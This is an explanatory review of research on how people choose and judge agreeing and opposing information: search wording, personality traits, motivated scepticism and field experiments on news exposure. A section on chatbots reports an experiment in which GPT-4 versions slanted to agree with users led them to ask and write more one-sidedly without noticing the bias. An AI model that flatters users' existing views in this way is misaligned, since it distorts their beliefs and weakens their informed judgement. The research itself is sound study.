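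Leung and Urminsky had more success when they changed the results, using a search engine they built that could secretly replace or broaden what people's searches returned. Among 770 people who searched for how age affects thinking, those shown a balanced selection ended up with a more positive view than those shown results for their own search terms (3.88 versus 3.28). Participants found the broader results just as useful and relevant.

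These averages show that broader results changed people's conclusions, but not that people on opposite sides moved closer together. The evidence for that comes from the caffeine study with the fixed broad search.

People's own searches can also lead them to opposing evidence. In one study, participants who saw results for their own search terms ended up about as negative about caffeine as those who saw results for "caffeine health risks". Google's results for the most common caffeine searches also lean negative. A coffee lover who worries that coffee causes palpitations and looks it up will find plenty of articles that support her worry. The roaster would do the same search to prepare for her debate.

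We know less about how much search wording matters when people hold strong views. Leung and Urminsky mostly chose topics on which people can easily change their minds, and they expect broader results to help less when people resist changing them. Their one example from partisan politics covers the period between the 2020 American presidential election and the inauguration. The more Republican a state was, the more its residents searched for "Trump win" or "Trump won" instead of the same phrases about Biden (a correlation of 0.53 across the states and Washington, DC). But state totals can't show what individual partisans typed, and people may have picked up the phrases from the news around them.

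### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot could make searching less one-sided, because it can summarise several sources in one answer. But people may put more of their opinions into a conversation than into a few keywords. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested this with 115 Americans, who researched and wrote a short essay on universal health care, student debt, or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. For each topic, every system drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

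For each person, Sharma and colleagues took the percentage of questions that favoured the person's existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The difference averaged 1.5 points on the search page, 15.0 with the plain chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave links. People asked the chatbots only about three and a half questions each, so a gap of 15 or 16 points is roughly half a question per person. About three-quarters of all questions favoured neither side.

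The comparison also leaves out how people on the search page chose which links to open. Their queries were almost perfectly balanced, but they opened an average of 4.5 agreeing articles and 3.3 opposing ones. Chatbot users had no list of articles to choose from, so more of their selection may have happened in their questions.

People asked the chatbots more one-sided questions but did not write more one-sided essays, and their stated attitudes barely changed with any system. The only clear sign of a further effect came when participants read two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, chatbot users agreed with the article that matched their views about 1.8 points more than with the other one, compared with 0.8 points for search users. No more than 40 people used each system, so this result needs repeating.

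The chatbot's own slant made a larger difference. Sharma and colleagues recruited 148 more people to use versions that favoured or opposed their views, and compared them with the 75 who had used the neutral chatbots.

| Chatbot's slant | Agreeing minus opposing questions | Agreeing minus opposing sentences in essay |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 42.9 points | 51.7 points |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 34.8 points |
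| Opposed the user | 12.3 points | 15.6 points |

People asked far more one-sided questions when the chatbot agreed with them, yet they didn't rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral one. They did notice the bias when it opposed them. The chatbot may have prompted some of the one-sided questions. One participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" before asking for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, apparently accepting an offer.

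The opposing chatbot didn't make people's questions more balanced. Their essays were more balanced, though the difference just missed statistical significance. People can apparently take in opposing material they wouldn't have asked for.

The chatbots in these experiments date from 2023, and newer ones may respond differently to a slanted question. But even if a chatbot mentions the other side, the wording of the question could still affect what people believe. Leung and Urminsky had 774 people read ChatGPT-3.5's answers to one of two opposite queries. The answers acknowledged the opposing view, but beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which answer people had read.

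Balancing the information more thoroughly seems to have a larger effect. In another study, 793 people asked a chatbot about age and mental abilities. It gave either the most relevant answer or an equally long one that covered several perspectives. People who got the broader answer ended up with more positive beliefs (3.98 against 3.40) and found it just as useful.

Some search tools also rewrite the question before searching. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". But it didn't do this consistently, and people who used it to look up caffeine's benefits still ended up with different beliefs from people who looked up its risks.

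## Dogmatism, curiosity and receptiveness: differences between people

Two coffee roasters can have the same savings at stake, be equally sure that coffee is harmless and face the same radio debate, yet only one reads the hostile doctor's articles. Psychologists explain some of these differences by traits, lasting tendencies that people show across many topics. Researchers have studied defensive confidence and several other traits.

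A trait can affect how much someone reads as well as which side she reads. Suppose one coffee roaster opens eight articles that defend coffee and four that attack it, while another opens two that defend it and one that attacks it. They are equally selective by the usual measure, since two-thirds of the articles each opens defend coffee, but the second roaster has seen only a quarter as much criticism.

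### Dogmatism and not looking

Dogmatism means holding beliefs rigidly, whether or not they are accurate. In *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020) tested whether dogmatic people look for less information even when they have no reason to care about the answer. They studied 370 American adults, then repeated the study with another 364.

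Participants saw two flickering boxes, judged which contained more dots and said how sure they were. They could then give up 5 or 20 points for another look, in which the difference was easier to see, before giving a final answer worth 100 points if correct. After 100 rounds, they filled in questionnaires, which Schulz and colleagues used to calculate separate scores for dogmatism, political position from left to right, and "belief superiority", which is how much better people think their own policy views are than other people's.

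More dogmatic participants paid less often for another look, gave less accurate final answers and earned less money. Their first answers were about as accurate and confident as everyone else's, so overconfidence doesn't explain why they looked less.

The effect was small. Dogmatism and searching shared about 1.2 percent of their variation across the two samples. With an association of that size, about 53 or 54 percent of the more dogmatic half would search less than the typical participant, compared with 50 percent if dogmatism and searching were unrelated.

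To see when dogmatic people searched less, Schulz and colleagues modelled the chance that someone would pay for another look as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 K)}}$$

where C is her confidence and K is the cost. The number β₀ is her general willingness to look, and β₁ and β₂ are the effects of confidence and cost. For most people β₁ is negative, because they look less when they feel sure. Dogmatic people had a lower β₀ and a β₁ closer to zero, but reacted to cost like everyone else.

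Dogmatic people feel doubt as others do but are less likely to act on it, as an invented example illustrates. The example leaves out the cost and sets C to 0 for a guess and 2 for near certainty. Someone with β₀ = 1 and β₁ = −1.5 looks again 73 percent of the time when guessing and 12 percent when nearly certain. A more dogmatic person with β₀ = 0.4 and β₁ = −1.2 also looks again 12 percent of the time when nearly certain, but only 60 percent when guessing.

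Strong political views did not have the same effect. People with more extreme politics searched slightly more in the first sample and slightly less in the second, and belief superiority made no clear difference in either. People on the far left and far right tended to be more dogmatic, especially on the right, so researchers who measured only extremity might attribute the effect of dogmatism to strong views.

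Schulz and colleagues call the dogmatic pattern a form of confirmation bias, because people who don't check their doubtful answers miss the evidence that would correct them. It isn't a preference for agreement, though, since participants couldn't choose a display that favoured their first answer. Participants also knew that the extra look was always helpful, whereas someone who expects further reading to be unreliable may have a good reason to stop.

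*Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* also reports that more dogmatic people sampled less information. The evidence that closed-minded people choose more one-sided information is weaker, because the large difference in the meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues comes from only three studies.

### Authoritarians who read about something else

In one of those three studies, Lavine, Lodge and Freitas (2005) found that a reminder of death made authoritarians more selective. The theory is that authoritarian values shape how people choose information only once a threat activates them.

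Klebba and Winter's replication with 1,118 Germans did not find this, and one effect went in the opposite direction. After reading about refugees coming to Europe, more authoritarian participants leaned more towards false articles that contradicted their view of vaccination. That was the only clear result among four tests (two threats, each with genuine and false news), and nobody had predicted it, so it may well be due to chance.

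Both experiments offered only articles about the issue. Hinckley and Harell (2020), in *Selective Exposure and the Authoritarian Dynamic*, gave participants a way to avoid the issue. In early 2017 they surveyed 1,978 Americans and 1,673 Canadians, and measured authoritarianism with questions about raising children, such as whether they should be obedient or think for themselves. Participants also picked the group they liked least from a list that included neo-Nazis, radical Muslims and feminists.

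About half of the participants could then choose one of four articles. Three were about a fictional local organisation made up of the group they liked least. One warned of the risks to the community, one defended the organisation's right to free speech, and one weighed both sides. The fourth was about inspiring moments from the Rio Olympics.

People most often chose to read about the Olympics, with 43 percent of choices, followed by the warning at 25 percent, the balanced article at 23 percent and the defence of free speech at 10 percent. Authoritarians were no more likely than other people to choose the warning, although it should have suited them best. Instead, they avoided the defence of free speech and, to a lesser extent, the balanced article. Among people who knew a lot about politics, authoritarians were about twice as likely as non-authoritarians to read about the Olympics.

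Without the Olympics article, this avoidance could easily be mistaken for a preference for articles that agree with the reader. Suppose that of 100 authoritarians, 25 choose the warning, 5 the defence of free speech and 70 something else. If we count only the one-sided articles, 83 percent of their choices agree with them, even if the warning is no more popular among them than among anyone else.

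The child-rearing questions are a rough measure, since people's answers were not very consistent from one question to the next. Hinckley and Harell also assumed that authoritarians would agree with the warning instead of first asking their views on free speech. They measured how readily thoughts of death came to people's minds, but used this to study political tolerance rather than the choice of article, so their experiment doesn't test whether threat makes authoritarians more selective.

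### Receptiveness and humility

In *Why Won't You Listen to Me?*, Minson, Chen and Tinsley (2018) tested whether people who say they like hearing from opponents choose sources differently. They wrote an 18-item questionnaire to measure receptiveness to opposing views. In one study, people who scored as more receptive took a larger share of their information from senators of the opposing party.

Another study followed voters from the 2016 American election to Donald Trump's inauguration. Among his opponents, those who had scored higher on the questionnaire around election day were more likely to watch the ceremony. The published version of *Why Won’t You Listen to Me?* reports that they also chose a more balanced set of news outlets for later. All these voters had some practical reason to hear the new president, so usefulness alone doesn't explain why only some watched.

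Receptiveness therefore predicts people's choices as well as how they describe themselves, though choosing an outlet to read later isn't the same as reading it. *Friends on the Other Side* (2025) defines receptiveness as willingness to engage with information from opposing perspectives, which is nearly the behaviour it is supposed to predict, so calling the roaster receptive doesn't explain much about why she reads the doctor. The questionnaire is still useful for finding people like her, but the reason for their willingness could be curiosity, defensive confidence or a history of pleasant arguments.

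Receptive people may also come across more opposing views without looking for them, since *Friends on the Other Side* links receptiveness to forming relationships across political lines. Minson and Chen (2022) argue in *Receptiveness to Opposing Views* that how receptive someone is in a conversation depends strongly on how the other person behaves. The roaster might happily read a polite critic and refuse to read a rude one, even though her questionnaire score hasn't changed.

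Receptiveness seems to be less common among people with strong views. Kass (2025), in *The Relationship between Political Orientation and Receptiveness to Opposing Political Views*, surveyed 370 subscribers to an online news programme and found lower receptiveness among those with more polarised attitudes and among liberal Democrats. The trait may still matter when views are strong, but to find out, researchers would have to compare receptive and unreceptive people who are equally committed to the same view. Trump's opponents come fairly close to such a group, but their opposition can range from mild dislike to despair.

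Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's knowledge is limited and one's beliefs may be wrong. People's descriptions of their own humility are a poor guide to whether they seek out opposing sources. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave 99 Polish students nine statements about their views on health. The students rated their openness to new information at an average of 4.63 out of 5, yet about 60 percent said they preferred health sources that confirmed their beliefs to ones that challenged them.

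Someone can be open to new evidence and still prefer not to look for it, so the students weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. They also weren't given the option of saying they wanted both kinds of source. Rządeczka and colleagues don't report whether the humbler students were more likely to prefer sources that challenged them. They also asked students what they preferred rather than observing what they chose.

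Humbler students did judge what they read better. Each student read one of three AI-written conversations about exercise and mental health, two pseudoscientific and one accurate. Humbler students found the pseudoscientific conversations less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but humility made no difference to how credible they found the accurate one. A humble reader may therefore reject an opposing article because it is bad, a useful skill that is different from liking to have one's views challenged.

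### Curiosity about surprising evidence

Curious people enjoy being surprised, which gives them a reason to read opposing sources that is unrelated to fairness or humility. Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues developed a scale of science curiosity and found that it predicted how engaged people were with a science documentary clip better than education or a measure of science intelligence did.

In *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing*, Kahan, Landrum and colleagues (2017) studied how science curiosity relates to people's choice of news about climate change. They showed each participant two headlines, one reporting evidence for human-caused climate change and the other reporting evidence that cast doubt on it, and asked which story was more interesting. For some participants, the sceptical headline reported a surprising finding, such as growing ice in the Antarctic, while the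 other reported still more evidence of warming. For the rest, the headline supporting human-caused climate change was the surprising one.

The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, reports that people with low or moderate curiosity tended to choose familiar evidence for their own political side, while highly curious people chose surprising evidence against it. Scientific American's *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth* says the sample was 750 people chosen to represent the country.

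This measures what people choose to read, so the result doesn't depend on how open-minded they think they are. But the contrast is less sharp than the description suggests. PBS's *Scientific curiosity could bridge partisan divide new study says* reports that moderately curious liberal Democrats had a 44 percent chance of picking a surprising story that favoured climate sceptics. Choosing at random would have given 50 percent, so they showed little sign of avoiding it.

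Curious people may also want novelty more than disagreement. Opposing arguments are often new to people because, as Greenwald and Sakumura pointed out, most have heard more from their own side. They are less likely to be new to someone who has argued about the issue for years. A curious coffee roaster who knows every standard criticism of coffee might skip a doctor's latest article against it, expecting nothing new, and read about a surprising benefit instead. Curiosity may therefore do least to draw people to opposing sources when their strong views come from long experience of the argument.

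Kahan and colleagues compared people by political outlook, which only roughly indicates how strongly they felt about climate change. They also told participants to pick the most interesting story, which may have given curiosity more influence than it has when people want reassurance or need to make a decision.

### Reflective people and statistics

Reflective thinking is the habit of checking an answer that comes to mind too easily. Psychologists measure it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a man pays $60 for a pig and sells it for $70, then pays $80 to get it back and sells it again for $90. The question is how much he has made. (The answer is $20.)

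Justwan and Baumgaertner (2025), in *The effects of ideology and cognitive reflection on evidence gathering behavior*, gave seven such puzzles to 583 American adults and asked them to judge whether ending cash bail affects crime. Participants read that 100 of the 300 largest cities had ended cash bail, and could then open as many as ten pieces of evidence. Four gave the number of cities, with and without the reform, where crime had risen or fallen. Another four gave the opinions of leading Democrats, leading Republicans, a progressive think tank and the National Rifle Association, the gun owners' lobby. The last two gave the national totals.

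In the invented figures, crime had risen in 63 of the 100 cities with the reform and 126 of the 200 without it, or 63 percent of each group. Looking at all the figures matters because the first one alone could make the reform look harmful. The table shows the estimated chance that different people would open only one of the four figures or at least three of them.

| Participant | Only one figure | At least three figures |
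|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 4% | 76% |
| Very conservative | 37% | 27% |
| Solved no puzzles | 23% | 42% |
| Solved all seven puzzles | 6% | 73% |

These differences are large, but only 35 very conservative people took part, so the estimate for them relies partly on the trend among everyone else. Justwan and Baumgaertner also studied only one policy and hadn't registered their plans in advance.

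Someone who opens all four figures isn't choosing an opposing source, because the labels didn't reveal which side the numbers would favour. A supporter of the reform might want the complete figures to find out the truth, or because she expects them to prove her right. A reader who loves data may also get all of it from analysts she agrees with.

Which opinions people opened is a better test of whether they want to hear from opponents. Of the 276 participants who opened any, 38 percent opened only opinions from their own side, 13 percent only those from the other side, and 49 percent some from both. The estimated chance of opening both rose from 34 percent among people who solved no puzzles to 64 percent among those who solved all seven.

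But reflective people were also less likely to consult only the other side, which we wouldn't expect if they simply preferred opposing views. They seem to want to hear both sides. Part of the effect may come from how many opinions they opened, because a participant who opened only one could not count as having consulted both sides.

Liberals and conservatives didn't clearly differ in whether they consulted their own side, the other side or both, which fits Frimer and colleagues' finding that the two groups are about equally selective. They did differ in how much of the data they examined. Reflection made moderates and conservatives, but not liberals, less likely to consult only their own side's opinions, and Justwan and Baumgaertner have no explanation for this.

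Reflection may not have the same effect on people with strong moral views. Justwan and Baumgaertner suggest that on moral issues, reflective people may question whether more data are relevant and rely on their values instead. For example, a reflective person who opposes the death penalty because she thinks the state should never kill has little reason to look up murder rates.

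## How people with strong views read the opposing sources they meet

A coffee roaster who opens an article by a doctor critical of coffee may not give it a fair hearing. She might check how many people he studied and who paid for the research, though she never checks either for an article in her trade magazine. Psychologists use the term "biased evaluation" for judging evidence more harshly when its conclusion contradicts one's own view. Researchers can't detect it with an experiment that only counts which articles people open.

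### Choosing arguments and judging them

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action with 262 politics students at Stony Brook University in New York. Each student chose which arguments to read about one issue and rated arguments about the other.

In the choice task, students could open eight of 16 arguments on a computer screen. Before opening an argument, they could see only its source. On gun control, the sources were the two main parties, the National Rifle Association and a group called Citizens Against Handguns, and students knew which side each was on. Taber and Lodge told the students to be even-handed, because they would have to explain the issue to other students.

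For the rating task, everyone read the same eight arguments, four on each side, and scored each one's strength from 0 to 100. The arguments came from real campaign groups and parties. Taber and Lodge edited them to be similar in length and complexity, and other students had rated the two sides about equally strong. Taber and Lodge again asked participants to set their feelings aside.

The table shows how closely students' attitudes predicted what they chose and how they rated it. In the choice task, a slope of 0.7 means the share of arguments taken from a policy's supporters would be 70 percentage points higher for students most in favor of the policy than for those most against it. Each cell gives the lowest and highest slope across the two issues and two experiments.

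| Students | Slope for choices | Slope for ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Least politically knowledgeable third | 0.17 to 0.41 | −0.23 to 0.69 |
| Most politically knowledgeable third | 0.59 to 0.78 | 0.48 to 0.67 |
| Third with the weakest attitudes | 0.04 to 0.54 | 0.05 to 0.48 |
| Third with the strongest attitudes | 0.39 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.65 |

How much students knew made the clearest difference to which arguments they chose. The most knowledgeable students took 70 to 75 percent of their arguments from their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for instance, typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republicans and two from the other side. The strength of students' attitudes had no consistent effect on what they chose.

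Attitude strength had more effect on ratings, but only for affirmative action. On that issue, the slope rose from 0.08 among students with weak attitudes to 0.65 among those with strong ones in the first experiment, and from 0.05 to 0.49 in the second. On gun control, the slope hardly changed in either experiment. Each group had only about 20 students, so the individual slopes are imprecise.

The computer also secretly timed the students. On average, they spent only a second or two longer on opposing arguments than on agreeing ones, but knowledgeable students and those with strong attitudes spent 25 to 50 percent longer. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. Opposing arguments prompted far more thoughts than agreeing ones, and almost all of those thoughts were attacks. Taber and Lodge call this extra effort to refute the other side a disconfirmation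 bias.

A strong view can make someone read an opposing argument more carefully than one she agrees with, but also make her less likely to accept it. In web-tracking studies that measure reading time, this careful reading would be counted as interest in the other side. Similarly, the facts that help a reader understand an argument also help her attack it.

### Whether balanced reading drives people apart

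If people attack opposing arguments and accept agreeing ones, reading both sides might make their views more extreme, which researchers call attitude polarisation. To test for it, Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after each task and calculated the slope relating the later scores to the earlier ones. A slope of 1 means attitudes did not change on average, and a slope above 1 means people on both sides moved further from the middle.

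Taber and Lodge measured students' attitudes before and after they rated arguments on affirmative action and gun control. A slope above 1 between the two sets of scores means that attitudes became more extreme. Among students with strong attitudes, the slope was 1.30 for affirmative action and 1.21 for gun control, compared with 1.02 and 0.91 among those with weak attitudes. The most knowledgeable third also became more extreme on both issues (1.27 and 1.15). Random error in the first set of scores can't easily explain these results, because it would normally pull a slope below 1. But the groups had only about 40 students, and some of the slopes only just differ from 1. The second measurement also came within the same hour, so the change might not have lasted until the next day.

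Students also became more extreme after the choice task, but this is less surprising because those who had read six arguments from their own side and two from the other could have been persuaded by the greater number. The rating task is better evidence of biased reading because everyone read the same balanced set of arguments.

Taber and Lodge also found that the students who chose or rated arguments most one-sidedly became more extreme, while the least biased students didn't. This doesn't prove that the bias caused the change. In the Spanish experiment on refugees, which Warren (2022) describes in *This cognitive bias can push people into more extreme ideological positions*, people chose which side's arguments they would read a few months later, but the researchers never showed them any. Five months later, among people who opposed more support for refugees, those who had chosen their own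 side's arguments had less favourable attitudes to diversity than those who had chosen the other side's, even after allowing for their earlier attitudes. Those who chose their own side's arguments may have been people who avoid the other side everywhere, or whose views were already hardening.

### The death penalty experiment and its successors

The best-known study of biased evaluation is a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They recruited 48 people with strong views for or against the death penalty and showed them invented studies of whether it deters murder. As Ditto and colleagues explain, the researchers kept each study's method the same and changed only its result. Both sides thought the research was better when its result supported their view.

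Lord and colleagues also reported that participants became more extreme, but that finding is much weaker because they asked people whether their views had changed instead of measuring attitudes before and after. Taber and Lodge list three later sets of experiments, from 1993 to 1996, that measured attitudes directly and failed to find polarisation. They suspect that those experiments used arguments too dull to provoke anyone, or relied on a single question whose scale left extreme people no room to become more extreme.

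The bias in judging quality has held up better, though it now looks smaller. In Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis, the 1979 experiment has a correlation of 0.64 between people's politics and their judgements. Five later studies of how people judged information about the death penalty found correlations between 0.08 and 0.29, and most had far more participants than the original. The average correlation across all 51 studies was 0.245, which converts to a d of about 0.5. This is similar to Hart and colleagues' average of 0.46 for choices in politics.

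Even this average may be a little high, because the published studies averaged 0.27 and the nine unpublished ones only 0.14. The bias was about as large for scientific evidence as for other information, so giving people data instead of opinions doesn't seem to prevent it.

Ditto and colleagues left out Taber and Lodge's experiments because the arguments for each side differed in content. A supporter of gun control may rate the arguments for it more highly because she finds those particular arguments better. This explanation doesn't work when only the result of a study changes, but another one does.

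### When harsher scrutiny is reasonable

In 2008, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defended people who examine opposing evidence more closely than supporting evidence. Nobody has time to check everything, and a surprising result is more likely to contain a mistake than an expected one. Scientists also look harder at anomalies. A reader who finds a real flaw in a study has learned something, so she should give the study less weight. In 2014, Jern, Chang and Kemp showed mathematically that people who follow Bayes' rule can sometimes change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence.

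Suppose the roaster, who is 80 percent sure that coffee is harmless, reads one study that agrees with her and one that doesn't. If studies are careful as often as the health magazines were, and as accurate, she should give the agreeing study a 55 percent chance of being careful and the opposing one a 26 percent chance. So she can reasonably rate them differently, even if their published methods look the same.

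However, she should still be 80 percent sure of her opinion of coffee, because the two studies cancel out. In this example, harsher ratings of opposing evidence are reasonable but polarisation isn't.

Now suppose she has time to check one study thoroughly and picks the opposing one. If she finds that it is careless, it tells her nothing, and she should become 90 percent sure that coffee is harmless because only the agreeing study is left. If she finds that it is careful, she should drop to 51 percent. She expects the first result 74 percent of the time and the second 26 percent of the time, and

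$$0.74 \times 0.90 + 0.26 \times 0.51 \approx 0.80$$

Selective scrutiny therefore shouldn't change her confidence on average. She may become surer after most of the articles she checks, but she has to become much less sure after the rest. If a reader checks a hundred opposing studies and never becomes less sure, either they all happened to be weak, which is very unlikely, or she isn't checking them honestly.

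A single experiment can't easily show that a reader who rejects opposing arguments is biased, because everyone in it reads the same few arguments. If those arguments are flawed, people who examine them closely should move away from them. Taber and Lodge recorded whether students' thoughts attacked an argument, but not whether the attacks were sound. Knowledgeable students may have made more criticisms because they spotted more real mistakes, though this would hardly explain why students with the opposite view found mistakes in different arguments.

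Taber and Lodge accept that a carefully considered attitude may deserve more trust than a campaign group's latest argument. They think scepticism becomes bias when it is unreasonably resistant to change, and especially when it leads people to avoid information. They doubt that experiments can show exactly where that point lies.

Ditto and colleagues argue that asking about a study's quality avoids much of the problem, because a person's opinion of the death penalty shouldn't affect her judgement of a study's method. I think this is true only if the description she reads includes everything relevant about the method. It usually doesn't, so a surprising result gives her reason to suspect a mistake that the description leaves out. They concede that no experiment of this kind can fully separate motives from expectations, since researchers have to change the information to change what people want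 to believe.

Two kinds of experiment could better distinguish reasonable scepticism about an opposing study from an effort to defend one's views. In the first, researchers would vary whether the study is sound. Reasonable sceptics who look closely should move towards a sound study, while people defending their views should find fault whether or not it is sound. In the second, researchers would ask people to judge the study's method before seeing the result, then measure how much their judgement changes afterwards and whether their prior beliefs justify that change.

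One way to tell whether people judge evidence by their hopes or their expectations is to study people whose hopes and expectations differ. An anxious coffee drinker, for example, may want coffee to be harmless but expect it to be harmful. If he is harsher on a study that finds harm, he is probably defending what he hopes is true, and if he is harsher on a study that finds none, he is relying on what he already believed. This test doesn't work on most political partisans, because they both want and expect their side to be right.

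### Following the other side on social media

In laboratory studies, people read a few arguments and quickly judge them. Several research teams have instead arranged for people to follow opposing sources for weeks or months. These experiments show whether opposing sources change people's views in daily life, though they don't directly measure whether people read those sources fairly.

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 1,652 American Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. It reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side, though participants didn't know this in advance. The account also posted a picture of an animal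 twice a day and deleted it before a weekly quiz, which tested whether people were paying attention. About half of those who followed the account could identify the animal.

Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale based on ten questions about policy. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance. Bail and colleagues also estimate an effect of 0.60 points for the Republicans who followed the account most attentively. They get that figure by attributing the whole effect of the offer to the 53 people who answered every question about the messages correctly, so the smaller figure is safer.

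The experiment measured opinions about policy rather than knowledge of facts, and its final survey came at the end of the month. It therefore can't show whether Republicans learned anything from the messages or whether the change lasted. It also can't show whether anyone would have kept following such an account without pay. Bail and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of the change either. It might have come from reading more about politics of any kind, or from a dislike of the political elite whose messages the account reposted.

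Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, found no such backfire on Facebook. In early 2018, he offered 37,494 American users up to four liberal news outlets, up to four conservative ones, or none. The survey told people that the outlets could show them new perspectives and gave them a button to follow them. Levy did not pay anyone to subscribe. Even so, 48 percent of those offered opposing outlets accepted at least one, compared with 59 percent of those offered agreeing outlets, according to his conference slides.

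That gap is much smaller than most laboratory experiments suggest. However, subscribing takes only one click, and subscribers can scroll past an outlet's posts or may see few of them in the first place. According to Levy's figures for the first two weeks, quoted in *Does diverse news decrease polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people offered opposing outlets saw 31 extra posts from them, while those offered agreeing outlets saw 64. An ordinary feed held more than 2,300 posts in that time. Part of the difference arose because Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets they had subscribed to.

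People nevertheless visited the opposing outlets' websites more often. Two months later, Levy found no change in their political opinions, but those offered opposing news felt slightly less hostile to the other party than those offered agreeing news. The gap between their feelings towards the two parties was smaller by 0.58 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, or by 0.96 degrees among people who subscribed because of the offer. Among Americans as a whole, the gap had grown by 4 to 11 degrees over the 20 years to 2016, depending on the survey sample. Levy paid nobody to subscribe, and participants could unsubscribe whenever they liked.

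The two experiments may have had different results because people saw different material. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes that Levy used news outlets, whereas the Twitter accounts also spread messages from politicians and commentators. A news report can contain facts that are new to the reader, while a politician's message is more likely to attack the reader's party.

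### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and paid some of them to watch its more liberal competitor, CNN. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that the 763 participants were overwhelmingly strong conservatives and watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week.

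Broockman and Kalla explain in Picot's interview, *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that everyone in the experiment had said they were willing to watch CNN for money. The researchers then paid a random 40 percent of them $15 an hour to do so for four weeks in September 2020, provided they passed quizzes about the programmes. These participants answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly on average and watched nearly six hours a week. The researchers never told them to stop watching Fox, as Truth or Fiction points out, but the payments reduced how much of it they watched.

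Three days after the payments ended, the factual beliefs of the people paid to watch CNN had changed. According to *Yale Alumni Magazine's* report *Changing the channel*, they were 6 percentage points more likely than the unpaid group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden wanted to end police funding. Their support for voting by post was 7 points higher.

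Their broader attitudes changed less. They rated Donald Trump about 3 degrees lower on a 100-degree scale, but they trusted Biden no more than before, and their opinions on policing, race and climate change stayed largely the same. Picot reports no effect on how they voted.

They also became more likely to doubt that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, but their opinion of CNN didn't improve. People seem able to learn from an opposing source without coming to like it. Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to what each channel left out. Fox said little about Trump's mistakes in the pandemic, and CNN said little about his diplomatic successes in the Middle East. An opposing source is most useful against this kind of bias, known as bias by omission.

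Lempinen writes that two months later, most of the viewers had stopped watching CNN and their opinions had returned almost completely to where they started. Kalla is more cautious in *Yale Alumni Magazine*, calling the later data inconclusive. Either way, most of these viewers didn't choose to keep watching the other side after a month of doing so, despite some evident benefit.

Broockman and Kalla's results also count against Taber and Lodge's theory, which predicts that people will become more extreme even when most of what they read opposes their views, until the evidence reaches some tipping point. The Fox viewers moved towards CNN's account within a month. A simpler explanation is that they heard facts that were new to them, while Taber and Lodge's students read familiar arguments about gun control and affirmative action that they already knew how to answer. The Fox viewers may also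 have reached the tipping point quickly. *PoliSciData's Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, likewise stresses sustained exposure to new information.

### How common backfire is

Backfire, in which people move further away from an opposing view after meeting it, appears to be the exception in field experiments on opposing sources. Bail and colleagues found it among Republicans but not clearly among Democrats, and neither Levy nor Broockman and Kalla found it. In another American experiment, by Guess and colleagues, following opposing outlets affected neither opinions nor feelings about the parties (cited in Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025, *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*). Bail and colleagues also cite two studies that failed to reproduce an earlier finding that factual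 corrections backfire.

Showing people less from sources they agree with doesn't seem to change their attitudes much. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment during the 2020 American election that cut what 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They saw more from sources on the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed, including how extreme their views were and how they felt about the parties.

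The longest of these experiments took place in Türkiye, where the government controls much of the news. Bowles and colleagues assigned each of 4,720 people to an outlet that supported or opposed the government, usually on the side they disagreed with. For seven months in 2021 and 2022, participants followed their outlet on social media, received its headlines every week through an app, and could win rewards in monthly quizzes about its articles.

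Opponents of the government who followed its media became 5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the ruling party. Supporters who followed opposition media became 6 points less likely to say so, but they became unsure how they would vote rather than switching to the opposition. Following pro-government outlets backfired at first. After four months, people who did so had become somewhat more negative about the ruling party, but by the end they had moved towards it. An experiment that stopped after one month, like the one on Twitter, might have measured only the first reaction.

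Bowles and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in hostility between political opponents. It had fallen by the fourth month, but this improvement had disappeared by the seventh. People can evidently come to agree more with the other side without liking its supporters any better.

Unlike the Fox viewers, the Turkish participants were still using opposing outlets more than the comparison group a year after the rewards stopped. Seven months may be long enough to form a habit, and participants had come to trust the outlets more. Opposition media had also been less familiar to many people, so some may have discovered a source they would have liked all along. The effect on support for the ruling party lasted a year only among people who had followed pro-government media.

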